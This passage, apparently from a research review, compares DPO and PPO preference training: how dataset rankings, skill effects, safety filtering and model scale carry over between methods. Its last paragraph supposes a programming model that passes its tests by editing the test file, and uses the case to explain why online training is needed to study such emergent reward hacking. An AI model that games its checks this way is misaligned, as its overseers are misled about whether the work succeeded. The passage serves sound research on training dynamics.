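| Nectar | +1.6 | +1.9 | −6.1 | +0.5 | +11.5 | +3.5 |
| UltraFeedback | +4.2 | +5.4 | +0.8 | +2.6 | +12.7 | +14.9 |

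The five datasets rank in the same order by average score under both methods, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. Some of the differences are small enough to be noise, but the best and worst datasets are clear under either method. Preference training also added little factual knowledge under either method, since no run changed the factuality score by more than 0.6 points. A group that uses DPO to find which preference data are good overall can probably expect the result to apply to PPO.

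Conclusions about particular skills carry over less well from DPO to PPO. The programming score rose on all five datasets with PPO but fell on three of them with DPO, so the DPO results alone would suggest that preference training often harms programming. Nectar improved truthfulness almost as much as UltraFeedback did with DPO, but less than a quarter as much with PPO. Chatbot Arena's data lowered the safety score with both methods, but about twice as much with DPO.

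Data preparation that helps DPO can hurt PPO. In the safety experiments by Xu and colleagues, removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe made the DPO model safer but the PPO model less safe. A reward model can learn from such a pair which response is worse, which is useful when the policy generates something similar.

In the Meta team's experiments, the source of the responses mattered more than the loss function. If that holds more widely, findings from online DPO are more likely to apply to models trained with reinforcement learning than findings from offline DPO. Over-optimisation is a partial exception, because it followed a similar curve in offline DPO and in reinforcement learning against a reward model.

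Results may also fail to carry over to a larger model, even with the same training method. In Li's comparison, a GRPO variant beat DPO at 1.5 billion parameters but not at 0.5 billion. Li notes that this partly conflicts with a theoretical argument that GRPO and DPO are equivalent.

Studies that use both methods don't always allow a direct comparison. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* ran its reinforcement learning on Llama 3.1 and its DPO on GPT-4.1 mini. An effect that appears in both is more likely to be general, but an effect that appears in only one could come from either the method or the model. Running DPO on the same Llama model would separate these two explanations, and with only 438 pairs it would take little compute.

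DPO on a fixed dataset is least suitable for studying behaviour that first emerges during training. Suppose a programming model can pass its tests by editing the test file. In online training, it may do this by chance, get a high reward and do it more often. Offline DPO can reinforce this behaviour only if the preference pairs already contain it or something similar. A researcher can add examples to the dataset to study a model that edits tests, but has to train online to find out whether a model would learn to do so on its own.
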